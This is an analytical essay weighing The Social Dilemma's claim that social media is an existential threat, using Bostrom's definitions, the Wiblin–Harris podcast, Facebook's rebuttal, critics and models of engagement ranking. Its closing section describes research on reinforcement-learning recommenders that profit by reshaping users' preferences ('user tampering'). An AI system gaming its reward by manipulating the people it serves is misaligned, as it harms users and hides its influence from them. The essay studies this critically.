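# Is social media a greater existential risk than climate change? The case made in The Social Dilemma

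## What the film claims, and what it says about climate change

*The Social Dilemma* is a 2020 American documentary about social media companies and the software that decides what their users see. Its director, Jeff Orlowski, interviewed people who had helped to build Facebook, Google, Twitter and similar companies and had come to think that the business was damaging society. Some of them call the damage an existential threat, meaning that it threatens the survival of civilisation or humanity. Orlowski had already made two documentaries about climate change, and he and his main speaker, the former Google employee Tristan Harris, often explain their worry about social media by comparing it with climate change. Neither man has said explicitly whether social media is the greater existential risk.

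### The film, its speakers and its audience

Orlowski's earlier films, *Chasing Ice* and *Chasing Coral*, used time-lapse pictures to make a slow change visible. He found his next subject when college friends who had gone to work in the technology industry told him that social media was an existential threat. He recalled in Science & Film's *Unwitting Victims*, an interview at the Sundance film festival, that he didn't believe them at first. Two years of talking to insiders changed his mind. His climate work also led him toward this view. He kept meeting Americans who denied climate change, and in Mizuho's *Speaker Series with Jeff Orlowski, Award-Winning Filmmaker and Founder of Exposure Labs* (2021) he attributed their certainty to the different version of the facts they saw every day.

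*The Film*, a page on The Social Dilemma's official website, lists 21 interviewees, just over half of them former staff of technology companies. Harris was a design ethicist at Google before he co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns to change the industry's incentives. Tim Kendall was Facebook's director of monetisation and then president of Pinterest. Jaron Lanier is a computer scientist and a pioneer of virtual reality. Orlowski says in WBUR's *'The Social Dilemma' Director Says The Internet Is Undermining Democracy* that he wanted former employees because their inside experience would give the message credibility. That experience makes them credible on how the products work, but much less so when they forecast the fate of civilisation, and the website presents none of the 21 as a specialist in climate or catastrophic risk.

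Between the interviews, actors play out a story about a family. A teenager called Ben accepts a bet that he can leave his phone alone for a week. Three men, who represent the software's goals of engagement, growth and advertising revenue, win him back with a notification about a former girlfriend and then feed him videos from an invented political movement, the "Extreme Center". He skips football practice to watch them and ends up at a rally that turns violent. These scenes illustrate the film's argument but are not evidence for it. One of the three men puts the chance that political videos will hold Ben's attention at 62.3 per cent, but that figure is scripted.

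The film premiered at Sundance in January 2020, and Netflix released it on 9 September. In the first 28 days it reached 38 million households in about 190 countries and 30 languages, according to Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. (The second author is the show's producer, Keiran Harris; Tristan Harris was the guest.) That is a very large audience for a documentary, but Netflix at the time counted a household after two minutes of viewing, where it had earlier required 70 per cent of a film, as FlixPatrol's *What are the most-watched Netflix movies and TV shows* explains. So 38 million households started the film, and we don't know how many reached the passages on existential risk, which come well past the middle.

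### The existential passages

Harris acknowledges that the claim sounds odd, and pictures a viewer scrolling on a phone and asking where the existential threat is. In the transcript published by Scraps from the Loft (2020), he answers that the danger is "the technology's ability to bring out the worst in society", with "the worst in society being the existential threat", and that the device itself is harmless. By the worst he means outrage, distrust, loneliness, polarisation, election hacking, populism, and an inability to concentrate on real issues. A society in that state, he says, becomes "incapable of healing itself" and slides into "a kind of chaos". He does not explain how the chaos would end in extinction, or why people could never recover from it.

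Lanier is more specific and goes further. If the status quo lasts "another 20 years", he says, "we probably destroy our civilization through willful ignorance". He predicts that we would fail to meet the challenge of climate change, degrade the world's democracies into "bizarre autocratic dysfunction", ruin the global economy, and not survive. He qualifies each prediction with "probably", and concludes, "I really do view it as existential". The crew filmed the interviews over several years, so his 20 years would end around 2040 or a little before.

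When an interviewer asks Kendall what worries him most, he replies that in the shortest time horizon it is civil war. Orlowski told WBUR that he doubted this at first but came to find it imaginable while editing the film. He extrapolated that people who see material every day that makes them angry will eventually act on their anger. He didn't estimate how likely that was.

### Climate change in the film

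Climate change comes up only a few times in the transcript. Justin Rosenstein, a co-inventor of Facebook's like button, says that Google completes the phrase "climate change is" differently for people in different places. A fictional video blogger in Ben's story treats the whole dispute over climate change as a trick to divide people. Near the end, Rosenstein compares the attention business with logging, whaling and oil extraction, all cases of companies profiting from something without paying for its destruction. Lanier's list of what social media would bring about also includes failure on climate change.

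Nobody in the transcript claims that social media is a greater threat than climate change. In his remark, Lanier treats a warmer, more dangerous world as part of the damage social media does, because it leaves people too ignorant or too divided to prevent that outcome. This makes a simple ranking difficult. If the harm from unchecked warming counts towards both dangers, comparing their totals means counting the same harm twice.

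### The comparison outside the film

Harris's favourite phrase for the problem is a "climate change of culture". In the Wiblin and Harris interview, he said that forty or fifty years ago, separate groups of scientists studied dying coral, melting glaciers, vanishing insects and acid oceans without yet having a theory that connected them. He similarly sees shorter attention spans, isolation, addiction, polarisation and the loss of shared truth as connected effects of one business model, which sells human attention to advertisers. His analogy is that both problems have many symptoms and one cause, but they could still differ enormously in size.

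In the same conversation, Harris called the film a kind of *An Inconvenient Truth* for the technology industry, after Al Gore's documentary about global warming. He said Gore's timescales may have been off, but what matters is whether the mechanism leads to gradual breakdown. This is a fair defence of a film about a trend, but it doesn't suit Lanier's 20-year claim, which is about timing.

His organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, also makes the comparison in an undated paper, *Technology is Downgrading Humanity*. The paper calls the harms "human downgrading" and says that, like climate change, they can be catastrophic. It adds that social media differs from climate change because only about 1,000 people would need to change what they are doing. That is a claim about how easy the problem is to fix, not about its size. The paper also uses "existential" quite loosely. In one passage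 the word refers to countries that lose out in global competition because their populations have become less productive and less healthy, which would be bad for those countries but nowhere near the end of humanity.

Orlowski tends to describe the two problems in terms of ecosystems. In the Mizuho conversation, the interviewer, John Buchanan, said the film presented social media as "almost equally an existential threat". Orlowski did not address the "almost equally", but answered that social media is breaking down our information ecosystem much as climate change is breaking down the natural one. In Velhan's *Climate Change, Technology, and the Role of Media Activism*, he calls climate change one of the "foundational" existential threats and reports that his friends in the industry thought the threat from social media was "on par with climate change". He also compares social media to fossil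 fuels, which people first welcomed as a pure benefit and whose harms showed up only later. He called social media "a similar problem" on those grounds in an interview with Inverse.

Two remarks come closer to calling social media a greater risk than climate change. Orlowski told WBUR that social media was "the biggest issue of our time". Harris told a TED audience in 2017, in a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, "I don't know a more urgent problem than this". Both men give the same reason, that this problem underlies the others. Harris repeats it in the film, calling the loss of agreed truth "the problem beneath other problems" because people who cannot agree on what is true cannot solve their other problems. This argument is about the order in which problems have to be solved, and it does not depend on social media killing anyone.

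Harris has since moved on to the dangers of artificial intelligence. In *Why AI Is Our Ultimate Test and Greatest Invitation* (Harris, 2025), he described what social media had done as a "totally preventable societal catastrophe". That is a severe judgment, but a weaker claim than calling social media an existential threat.

### The terms

A *recommendation system* is software that chooses and orders the posts, videos, accounts or groups that a user sees. On YouTube, for example, it picks the video that appears when another ends. *Engagement* is measured user activity, such as clicks, comments, shares and minutes of viewing. Orlowski gave Mizuho a made-up example of a user whose time on a site rose from 28 to 34 minutes a day after the company reordered the feed.

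Facebook's feed was originally *chronological*, showing friends' posts in order of time. Under *engagement-based ranking*, the system predicts which posts a user will interact with most and puts them at the top. *Amplification* is the extra exposure the system gives something compared with a stated baseline, usually the chronological feed. If a furious post would reach 100 people in a chronological feed but reaches 300 under engagement-based ranking, the system has amplified it threefold. If the post would reach 300 people either way, it is popular but not amplified.

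"Existential" has a much narrower technical meaning than its everyday one. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an *existential catastrophe* as the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for a good future. An *existential risk* is a risk of such an event. Bostrom grades risks by scope (how many people, over how many generations), severity and probability. An existential risk must be crushing in severity and affect all or almost all future generations. Extinction is the obvious case. A collapse from which civilisation never recovers would also qualify, though Bostrom notes that anyone who predicts one should explain why people would not rebuild.

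A *global catastrophe* kills or ruins a large share of humanity but leaves recovery possible. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger than the difference between peace and the first war, because the surviving one per cent could rebuild and go on to have perhaps a billion years of history. Most people think the opposite. If the survivors do rebuild, the first war is a global catastrophe, whereas the second is an existential one.

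Much of what the film's speakers fear does not meet this definition. The civil war Kendall fears could be horrific, but a country can recover from one. A ruined global economy can also recover. Autocracy would qualify only if it spread across the world and became irreversible. The only item on Lanier's list that meets the definition as stated is the last, that we don't survive, and he does not explain how that would happen except through the earlier items.

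That leaves the idea of a *risk factor*, a condition that raises the chance of existential catastrophe from other causes. The Los Angeles Review of Books, introducing an interview with the philosopher Toby Ord, described risk factors as things that will not wipe out humanity but could make it much more susceptible to whatever might. For example, widespread distrust of doctors makes a lethal epidemic harder to stop, even though it doesn't start one.

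### Three meanings of "greater"

Using these terms, we can distinguish at least three claims that someone might be making when they call social media a greater existential risk than climate change, and these claims need different evidence.

One is that social media has the higher *direct risk*, the chance that a threat itself brings about an existential catastrophe. To support this, someone would have to show how social media could lead to extinction or permanent collapse, and that this was more likely than the worst outcomes of warming. The boundary of direct risk is a little fuzzy. If online hatred helped to start a war and the war went nuclear, it would be simplest to attribute the deaths to nuclear weapons and count social media as a factor that raised the odds.

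Another reading is that social media contributes more to total risk, once its effect on other dangers is included. A threat that posed no direct risk but raised the combined chance of every other existential catastrophe from 10 to 11 per cent would add more risk than a threat with a direct risk of half a per cent and no effect on anything else. Climate change's indirect effects must be counted too, since droughts and migration may also make wars or epidemics more likely. Lanier's remark about failing to meet the challenge of climate change fits this reading.

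The remaining claim is that social media must be fixed first. This is what Harris and Orlowski mean when they speak of a problem underneath the others. A smaller problem can keep people from solving a larger one. Taken strictly, the claim implies that countries cannot make real progress on climate change while social media feeds stay as they are, so evidence of such progress would count against it. A weaker version holds only that better feeds would make every other problem easier to solve. That is reasonable enough, but it no longer says which problem must come first and is again a claim about how much social media adds to the total risk.

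## The film's argument, step by step, and the objections to it

Nobody in *The Social Dilemma* gives the whole argument for calling social media an existential threat. Different speakers supply different parts of it, sometimes far apart in the film. In order, the steps are:

1. Social media companies earn their money from people's attention.
2. Their software learns to show people whatever holds that attention.
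3. False, angry and extreme material holds it best.
4. Seeing such material changes what people believe and do.
5. Across billions of users, these changes destroy shared facts and trust.
6. A society without shared facts and trust can't solve its problems or heal itself.
7. The threat is therefore existential.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so modest doubts compound. Someone who gives each of the seven steps an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give the whole argument only about a 21 per cent chance of holding (0.8 to the seventh power).

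### What the speakers offer for each step

The evidence for step 1 is good testimony. In the Scraps from the Loft transcript, Tim Kendall recalls that Facebook hired him to work out how it would make money, and that he was among those who pushed for advertising. Facebook agrees that advertising pays for the service. The speakers disagree about what advertisers are buying. Justin Rosenstein says it is our attention. Jaron Lanier finds that too simple and says it is a slight, gradual change in how people think and behave. Loeb's *Flamethrowers and Fire Extinguishers* traces the film's term for the business, "surveillance capitalism", to Shoshana Zuboff, who says on camera that the companies sell certainty that an advertisement will work. Rosenstein's version requires only that people look at the screen, whereas Lanier's and Zuboff's versions already assume step 4.

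Former employees of social media companies also make the case for step 2. Jeff Seibert, a former head of consumer product at Twitter, explains that engineers give the computer a goal, and each day it gets slightly better at choosing posts that keep people on the platform longer. Sandy Parakilas, who worked at Facebook in 2011 and 2012, describes constant A/B tests, in which a company gives groups of users slightly different versions of a feature and compares what they do.

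The film supports step 3 with a mixture of experience, research and assertion. Guillaume Chaslot, who worked on YouTube's recommendations, says from experience that polarisation is very efficient at keeping people watching. Tristan Harris cites an MIT study in which false news travelled six times faster than true news on Twitter, but that study is about how stories spread, not how long they keep people watching. Parakilas adds, without offering evidence, that the system favours falsehood because the truth is boring.

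Zuboff provides the main research for step 4. She says Facebook ran experiments that got more people to vote in midterm elections, and concluded that it could alter behaviour and emotions without users noticing. She doesn't say how large the effects were. Getting people to vote is also very different from changing whom they vote for, let alone persuading them of a conspiracy theory. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt gives figures for rising self-harm among teenage girls and blames social media for it, but the figures don't show what caused the rise. Otherwise the film relies on individual stories, such as that of a basketball player who blamed YouTube for his belief that the Earth is flat.

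The evidence is thin by step 5. Roger McNamee, a technology investor, says Facebook has created 2.7 billion Truman Shows, after the film about a man whose whole world is the set of a television show. Orlowski similarly told WBUR (2020) that everyone now has an individual reality with individual facts. The only population data are in a news clip about a Pew survey of 10,000 American adults, which found polarisation at a 20-year high. That survey dates from 2014, so the comparison starts in 1994, a decade before Facebook existed, and it doesn't show what divided people. Rosenstein then remarks that cable television has the same problem "in spades", which weakens the film's case, and the film-makers deserve credit for keeping it in.

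Steps 6 and 7 have no study behind them. McNamee says that without some shared understanding of reality "we aren't a country". Harris says we would be unable to get out of any of our problems, and on The Jordan Harbinger Show he said that a society of addicted, distracted and confused people can't solve climate change or escape pandemics. Agreement on facts comes in degrees, but both men treat it as something a society either has or lacks. Harris's best example of a lasting falsehood is the story that the United States made HIV as a weapon. He told Wiblin that Soviet agents planted it in 1983, and that in a 2005 survey 27 per cent of African Americans still believed the virus came from a government laboratory. The story began two decades before Facebook, and although the distrust did real harm, doctors had effective treatments for HIV by 2005 anyway.

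Step 7 consists of assertions by Harris, Lanier and Kendall about the future. So the steps that would make social media an unpleasant business are better supported than the ones that would make it a threat to humanity.

### From dysfunction to permanent loss

Even if the first six steps are all true, a badly governed, distrustful society that can't fix itself is an existential catastrophe only if the damage is permanent. Two centuries of dysfunction would still leave almost all of humanity's possible future intact.

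One way to close the gap is to treat social media as a risk factor, because a society that can't cooperate might fail to stop a war or an engineered pandemic. The size of the risk would then depend mostly on the other danger. The alternative is to argue that the bad state would make itself permanent. McNamee comes closest to this when he says a dictator has never had a better tool than Facebook for controlling a population. But the world can hardly be heading at once for the tight control he describes and the chaos Harris describes.

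The film's case that the harm would be permanent depends on the phrase "incapable of healing itself." Yet in the closing scenes, interviewees call on viewers to help fix the problem. Harris says massive public pressure can turn the machine around, and Rosenstein says that people made these technologies and can change them. The two positions are consistent if the claim is a warning about what happens when nobody acts. The risk then depends heavily on how likely people are to act, which nobody in the film estimates.

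The proposed remedies are also rather small compared with the danger. Some speakers want regulation or a tax on data, and Zuboff would outlaw the markets, but much of the advice over the credits is about turning off notifications and keeping phones out of bedrooms.

### Wiblin's objections and Harris's replies

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Harris for the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2020, was sympathetic to the film's conclusions but only partly convinced by its arguments. He thought the producers had left too little room for counterarguments, so he raised several with Harris.

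In Wiblin and Harris, Wiblin pointed out that people have panicked about new technology many times before. They feared that Pac-Man would make children violent, and that bicycles would carry people off to other cities and damage their values. The bicycle example contradicts Harris's claim in the film that nobody got upset when bicycles showed up. Harris agreed that we should be critical of such fears, but said many of them had been accurate, such as the fear that television would isolate people. They hadn't, he said, come true in "the totally catastrophic way that we imagined". He thought the new element was scale, because social media influences about three billion people every day, so a tiny design choice can have a huge effect.

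Pac-Man and bicycles aside, he describes real harms that societies survived, which is a reason to worry about social media but not to call it an existential risk. According to the podcast's written introduction, there are more serious precedents: historians think the printing press probably generated religious wars across Europe, and radio helped Hitler and Stalin keep power. These were enormous catastrophes, but Europe recovered from them.

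A panellist makes the same objection to Harris in the film, and Randy Fernando, another interviewee, responds that processing power has grown about a trillionfold since the 1960s while human brains haven't changed. But that figure doesn't measure how much more persuasive computers have become.

Wiblin also worried that critics compare social media with an ideal world that never existed. Tabloids were sensational long before Facebook, television producers put cliffhangers before the advertisements, and in the 1970s some people famously knew nobody who had voted for Nixon. Harris replied that text makes credibility unusually easy to fake. Someone in pyjamas ranting about a conspiracy on live video would convince fewer people than the same claim posted with a link that looks like it comes from a local newspaper. This is plausible, but newspapers and pamphlets are also text, so it doesn't show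 that social media is worse than what it replaced.

Harris had a better answer when Wiblin suggested that people with odd beliefs would have found each other on ordinary websites anyway. He said that someone with a strange theory used to have to set up a site and attract visitors, whereas Facebook recommended groups to people automatically. This claim about amplification has a clear baseline, and researchers can check it.

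WhatsApp was harder for Harris to explain. Wiblin called it a kind of control group because it has no ranked feed, yet false rumours have spread there and possibly contributed to killings in India. Harris said that many users there were new to the internet and inclined to trust what others shared. He may well be right, but that would mean the problem comes from easy mass messaging among inexperienced users, which no change to a recommendation system would remove.

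Wiblin, who studied economics, also asked why people would keep choosing a product that harms them. Much of his own answer was that voters are hardly ever harmed by their own false beliefs about policy, because one vote almost never decides an election. Other people bear the consequences, so voters are free to believe whatever they enjoy believing. Harris added that attention isn't the same as choice, since drivers stare at car crashes but don't want more of them. And a teenager who deletes Instagram may lose her social life if her classmates stay on it.

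Wiblin's point about voters supports step 5 better than anything in the film. It explains how millions of choices, each harmless to the person making it, could together damage a democracy, without assuming that anyone is being controlled. But it applies just as well to newspapers and cable television.

An essay from AIER, a free-market research institute, takes the opposite view, stressing how easily people resist. They block advertisements, silence notifications and delete accounts, and the writer asks what the supercomputer can do about someone who has left Facebook. Harris had told Wiblin that people shouldn't need "their own personal hazmat suits" to use the internet safely. I think that is a fair complaint about who bears the burden, but it concedes that people can protect themselves.

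### Can evidence count against the claim?

When the conversation turned to evidence, Harris asked Wiblin to "zoom out and blur your eyes". He meant that we should look at where the incentives push, not at what YouTube's algorithm did in a particular month. He had two decent reasons. The companies keep changing their systems, so a study can be out of date by the time it appears. They also hold the data, which he compared to Exxon owning every station that measures carbon dioxide.

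The difficulty is how Harris treats studies that contradict him. Wiblin had sent him a paper that found YouTube's late-2019 recommendations were not radicalising viewers. Harris objected that the researchers had used anonymous browsing instead of real people's accounts, and that YouTube had improved because of its critics. Both could be correct, but no single study can count against his theory if a finding of harm supports it and a finding of no harm shows only that the system has changed or the researchers looked in the wrong place. When Wiblin later asked what he most worried about being wrong about, Harris said self-delusion in general, and added that he had nothing specific in mind.

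Harris's broad claim can still be tested against broad trends. Wiblin, who grew up in Australia, had the impression that Australians weren't much angrier about politics than they had been 10 or 15 years earlier, although they use the same platforms as Americans. Harris answered that social media amplifies whatever division a country starts with, so the effect shows up first in places that were already polarised. If he is right, then among countries with similar use of social media, the ones that began more divided should have polarised faster.

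Harris also gave some evidence against the strongest version of his own theory. He said that YouTube was radicalising people much less than it had two years before, and credited campaigners like himself. YouTube sold advertisements throughout that time. So the same business model can do much less damage when the public complains, and society had corrected some of the harm even though Harris argued that it was losing the ability to do so.

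The analogy with climate change doesn't support the appeal to trends either. Climate scientists can describe an overall direction because they have measured the parts, but the findings on social media are too mixed to show one. Techdirt's *The Evidence Just Doesn’t Support Any Of The Narratives* describes a research review of more than 150 pages in which every question about social media has studies on both sides. One paper found that posting about politics hardened people's existing preferences, while another linked getting news on Facebook to slightly less polarisation.

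### Facebook's rebuttal

Facebook's *What 'The Social Dilemma' Gets Wrong* (2020), which was circulating online at the start of October, makes seven points, on addiction, advertising, algorithms, privacy, polarisation, elections and misinformation. The company complains that the film-makers did not interview any current platform employees or any experts who disagreed with the film.

Facebook's strongest evidence is a 2018 change to its feed, which began to favour "meaningful social interactions" over viral videos. People then spent 50 million fewer hours a day on Facebook, which counts against the idea that the company will do anything to increase viewing time. But comments and shares are engagement too, so Facebook was still optimising the feed for a measure of user activity. Harris told Wiblin that the change had made political content on Facebook more polarising.

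Some of the other points answer claims that the film doesn't make. Facebook insists that it doesn't sell users' information, but Aza Raskin, one of the film's interviewees, says the same, explaining that the company does better by keeping the data and using it to predict behaviour. Facebook also notes that Netflix uses an algorithm to recommend films, including this one. In 2020, however, Netflix made its money from subscriptions and wasn't selling its viewers' attention to advertisers. A subscription service can still be hard to stop watching, and the AIER writer admits to staying up until five in the morning to finish a chess drama on Netflix.

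Facebook says that polarisation existed long before social media and that most of what people see is everyday material from friends and family. Both statements can be true even if the feed makes polarisation worse, especially among a minority who see a lot of politics. Facebook also says it removed over 22 million pieces of hate speech in the second quarter of 2020 and found more than 94 per cent of them before anyone reported them. That percentage covers only what Facebook removed, so it doesn't show how much hate speech the company missed. Swinburne University's *Netflix’s The Social Dilemma highlights the problem with social media* (2020) calls the company's response misleading and judges the film fairly accurate on how platforms harvest data.

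Facebook doesn't address steps 6 and 7 at all. It defends its products and leaves the fate of civilisation alone.

### Independent critics

The film annoyed reviewers with very different politics. *The Social Dilemma* (2020), a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, dismisses the whole film as moral panic. *No, Social Media Isn’t Destroying Civilization* (2020), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, also uses the phrase but adds that such panics usually distort something real and that the industry deserves the criticism it gets. I think Jacobin's reading is closer to the evidence for the early steps of the film's argument.

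Several critics accuse the film-makers of the manipulation they condemn. The economist David Henderson, writing for the Hoover Institution, complains that they give credentials only for speakers on their own side, and he observes on Econlib that only one sceptic appears in the film. Rutledge (2020), a media psychologist, recognised in the film many of the psychological techniques it vilifies. These criticisms are a reason to watch with some care, but they don't show that the film's argument is wrong.

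The acted scenes weaken the argument more. Three scheming men stand in for software that has no intentions, which makes the problem look like a conspiracy. An article from Santa Clara University reports that when an interviewer raised this with Harris, he saw the point and said he was a subject in the film, not its director. In response to the charge of exaggeration, he told Wiblin that most of his and his colleagues' remarks dated from early 2018, before the platforms had dealt with some of the problems. That excuses the speakers more than the film-makers, who added a passage about the coronavirus and could also have added a sentence about YouTube's changes.

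The Psychology of Technology Institute's *The Social Dilemma is a Great Conversation Starter* raises a concern about the search for a single cause. In 2020 Americans had a pandemic, mass protests and a bitter election, and it was tempting to blame everything on one culprit. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson was blunter, saying in the title of an essay included in Wiblin's reading list that the film got social media "mostly wrong".

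I think the most damaging criticism is that the film's speakers believe the industry's marketing of itself. Lee Vinsel, whom Vice introduces as a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, uses the term "criti-hype" for critics' habit of repeating a company's boasts about its technology as warnings. A company that sells advertising has good reason to want people to believe those boasts. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw relays the writer Cory Doctorow's version of the criticism, in which Mark Zuckerberg keeps pitching investors a "mind-control ray" that makes people buy things.

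In the film, McNamee says Facebook may be the greatest tool of persuasion ever created, and Zuboff says the companies sell certainty. But in the film's own invented auctions, an advertiser gets Ben's attention for between three and five cents, a price too low for a guaranteed customer. Harris is more careful. He told Wiblin that advertising is "not that persuasive overall", and that he is concerned about a business that needs technology to get better at influencing behaviour every year. The insiders have strong evidence that social media holds people's attention, but step 4 needs evidence that it changes their minds.

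### What insiders can and can't know

Former employees know what their companies measured and what managers cared about. Harris recalls that he once sent colleagues at Google a presentation about the company's responsibility for people's attention, and it spread until 400 people had it open at once. He heard that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had been told about it in three meetings in one day, but then nothing happened. Outsiders rarely get evidence like this about a company's priorities. Giving it can also be risky, which makes it more believable. Joe Toscano, who left Google in 2017, says he spent about eight months talking to lawyers before his interview. The NESS's *Review of The Social Dilemma* (2020) considers these accounts of corporate thinking the best thing in the film, and I agree.

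Facebook's complaint about old testimony is fair, because insiders' knowledge goes out of date. Parakilas describes the company as it was in 2011 and 2012, and Kendall arrived there in 2006 and ran monetisation for five years. Orlowski also picked former insiders who already saw a problem, so their agreement is little evidence of what most of the people who built these systems think.

Chamath Palihapitiya, Facebook's former head of growth, says in a clip that the company set out to manipulate people psychologically and did it "brilliantly". His admission is also a boast about his own work.

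Even a candid engineer may not know what the software does. Seibert says nobody really understands how the systems reach their goals, and Parakilas says that even the few experts can't fully predict what will happen to a given post. If they are right, people who have worked on a recommendation system would still have to check what it recommends to know what it promotes.

Harris emphasizes that many technology executives keep their own children off social media. He compares them to a doctor who wouldn't give his own child the surgery he recommends. But the doctor has seen and studied what the surgery does to patients. An executive who designed a feed has usually seen how long people stayed on it, which is different from knowing what it did to them. Aiken (2020) remarks in *The Social Diatribe* that for people who had long worked in this area, the film's alarm came about a decade late. Such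 researchers could have said more about effects on users than most of the former employees.

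## How ranking for engagement works: models and company documents

Step 2 of the film's argument, that software learns to show people whatever holds their attention, comes down to prediction and arithmetic. When someone opens a feed that uses engagement-based ranking, the system does roughly the following:

1. It gathers candidates, such as recent posts from friends, groups and pages, and often posts from strangers as well.
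2. For each candidate, a statistical model trained on past behaviour estimates the probability that this user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on.
3. It multiplies each probability by a weight, a number the company has chosen for that action.
4. It adds up the results to give the post a score.
5. It sorts the posts by score and puts the highest at the top.

As a formula:

score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₙ × pₙ)

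Here p₁ is the predicted probability of one action, such as a like, and w₁ is the weight on that action. The probabilities come from data, but people at the company choose the weights and so decide what kind of activity the feed will favour.

Real ranking systems are more complicated than these models. Facebook's ranking used more than 10,000 variables, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of a Washington Post analysis. An average post scored a few hundred points, while a few posts scored a billion or more.

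### A worked example

In January 2018 Adam Mosseri, then head of Facebook's News Feed, announced the switch to "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Facebook later cited this change in its reply to the film. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) wrote that the company would predict which posts each person might want to interact with and give priority to posts that start conversations. Wall Street Journal reporters Hagey and Horwitz (2021) published the MSI point values from internal documents in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. A like was worth one point. An emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a significant comment or a reshare with text was worth 30.

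Suppose the system is choosing between a friend's beach photograph and a provocative post about immigration, with these invented probabilities:

| Action | Points | Beach photograph | Immigration post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30% → 0.30 | 5% → 0.05 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 2% → 0.10 | 6% → 0.30 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 0.5% → 0.15 | 4% → 1.20 |
| Score | | 0.55 | 1.55 |

The user is six times as likely to like the photograph as the immigration post, but the post scores nearly three times as high and goes on top because the user is more likely to comment on it. With these probabilities, the photograph would rank higher only if a comment were worth less than about 1.4 points.

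The example may differ from Facebook's live ranking formula, because Hagey and Horwitz describe the points as the company's way of measuring whether the change had succeeded. The example also leaves out the multipliers Facebook applied, which depended on whether the people interacting were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

The arithmetic does not itself favour anger. If a friend announces the birth of a baby and the user has a 10 per cent chance of commenting, that post earns three points from comments alone and beats both of the others. Facebook said it wanted to promote this sort of post. The formula makes a feed angrier only if provocative posts attract more comments than happy ones. That depends on how people behave, so the company's researchers had to find it out.

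### When people's clicks don't match their wishes

A company that ranks posts this way treats what people do as evidence of what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) work out what happens when that assumption is wrong, using the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who takes the empty bowl as a sign of enjoyment will refill it, although the guest may have hoped someone would take it away.

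In their model each user has an impulsive self and a considered self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the considered self, for as long as its interest lasts.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in that time.
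- q is the chance, after each item, that the considered self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which the paper calls "moreishness".

The averages for one visit are then:

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items the user wanted and the second covers the items the user watched only on impulse.

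If W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, the user wants ten items. With no moreishness (p = 0), the user views ten items and gains 5 units of benefit. At p = 0.8 the user views 14 items and gains only 1 unit, and at p = 5/6 the user views 15 items and gains nothing. If p goes any higher, the considered self sees that visits do more harm than good and stops opening the app, so engagement drops to zero. A company that adjusts moreishness to get the longest possible visits therefore sets p at 5/6, where its users get no benefit.

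It could also have reached 15 items by making the content better. If p stays at zero and q rises to 14/15, the user views 15 items and gains 7.5. The visit is equally long in both cases, so a company that looks only at viewing can't tell which kind of improvement it has made.

The model by Kleinberg and colleagues formalizes Tristan Harris's remark that drivers stare at car crashes without wanting more of them. But it complicates the film's diagnosis, because the company in the model has no advertisers and cares only about its users' welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that engagement is a good guide to users' welfare when no content is very moreish and all of it has about equal value. They suggest that companies survey users to see whether longer visits leave them more satisfied.

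The paper contains no data from a real platform, so it can't show how moreish Facebook or TikTok is. It also assumes that people can judge how much good an average visit does them, so nobody in the model ends up worse off on average than someone who never joined. The harm in the model is much milder than the harm the film describes, and it affects individual users, not politics.

### Feedback loops

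The film also suggests that feeds draw people further and further into whatever they click on. At the AI company DeepMind, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied the conditions under which this would happen. In their simplest model, a person's interest in a topic changes each time the system shows it:

new interest = (1 + k) × old interest + b

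Interest settles at a fixed level if k is between −2 and 0, however often the topic appears, and grows exponentially if k is above 0. A second proof, which allows for chance, shows that interest is certain to rise or fall without limit if high interest tends to rise by at least some minimum amount at each step, low interest tends to fall in the same way, and no single step is too large.

They then simulated one user, 100 items and five recommendation systems. Each system showed five items at a time for 5,000 rounds. A click moved the user's interest in an item by a small amount, and ignoring the item moved it by the same amount in the other direction. Four of the systems quickly narrowed the feed to the few items that reinforced themselves most. The fifth chose items at random, and the user's interests still drifted, but far more slowly. Systems with direct access to the user's interests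 caused faster runaway than systems that had to learn them by trial and error.

The best remedies were to keep showing some random items and to keep adding new ones at a steady rate. People post new material on social media every second, but this doesn't necessarily provide the second remedy, because an "item" in the paper can also be a whole category. For example, a thousand new videos about the flat Earth would all belong to one existing topic.

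Jiang and colleagues say that the user's own psychology determines whether interests run away, and that the recommendation system only speeds this up or slows it down. They chose to simulate a user whose interests would run away. A person who gets bored of a topic after a week has a k below zero, and the same software would do that person no such harm. They don't estimate k for real people, and they leave out friends and other users, who could pull someone back or push them further.

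### Systems that gain by changing people

In his interview with Wiblin, Harris makes the more worrying claim that companies profit by using software to make people more predictable. If he is right, the software is changing people's interests as well as responding to them.

Whether training favors this behavior depends on how far into the future designers have the software optimize. A system optimized for the short term shows whatever the user is most likely to click now. Designers can instead use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to get the most reward over many steps. Such a system may accept fewer clicks today if that makes the user more likely to click later.

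*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines "user tampering" by comparing two versions of the same system. One is trained in the real setting, and the other in an imaginary setting where recommendations have no effect on what users later prefer. If the two would ever make different recommendations in the same situation, the first is exploiting its influence over the user.

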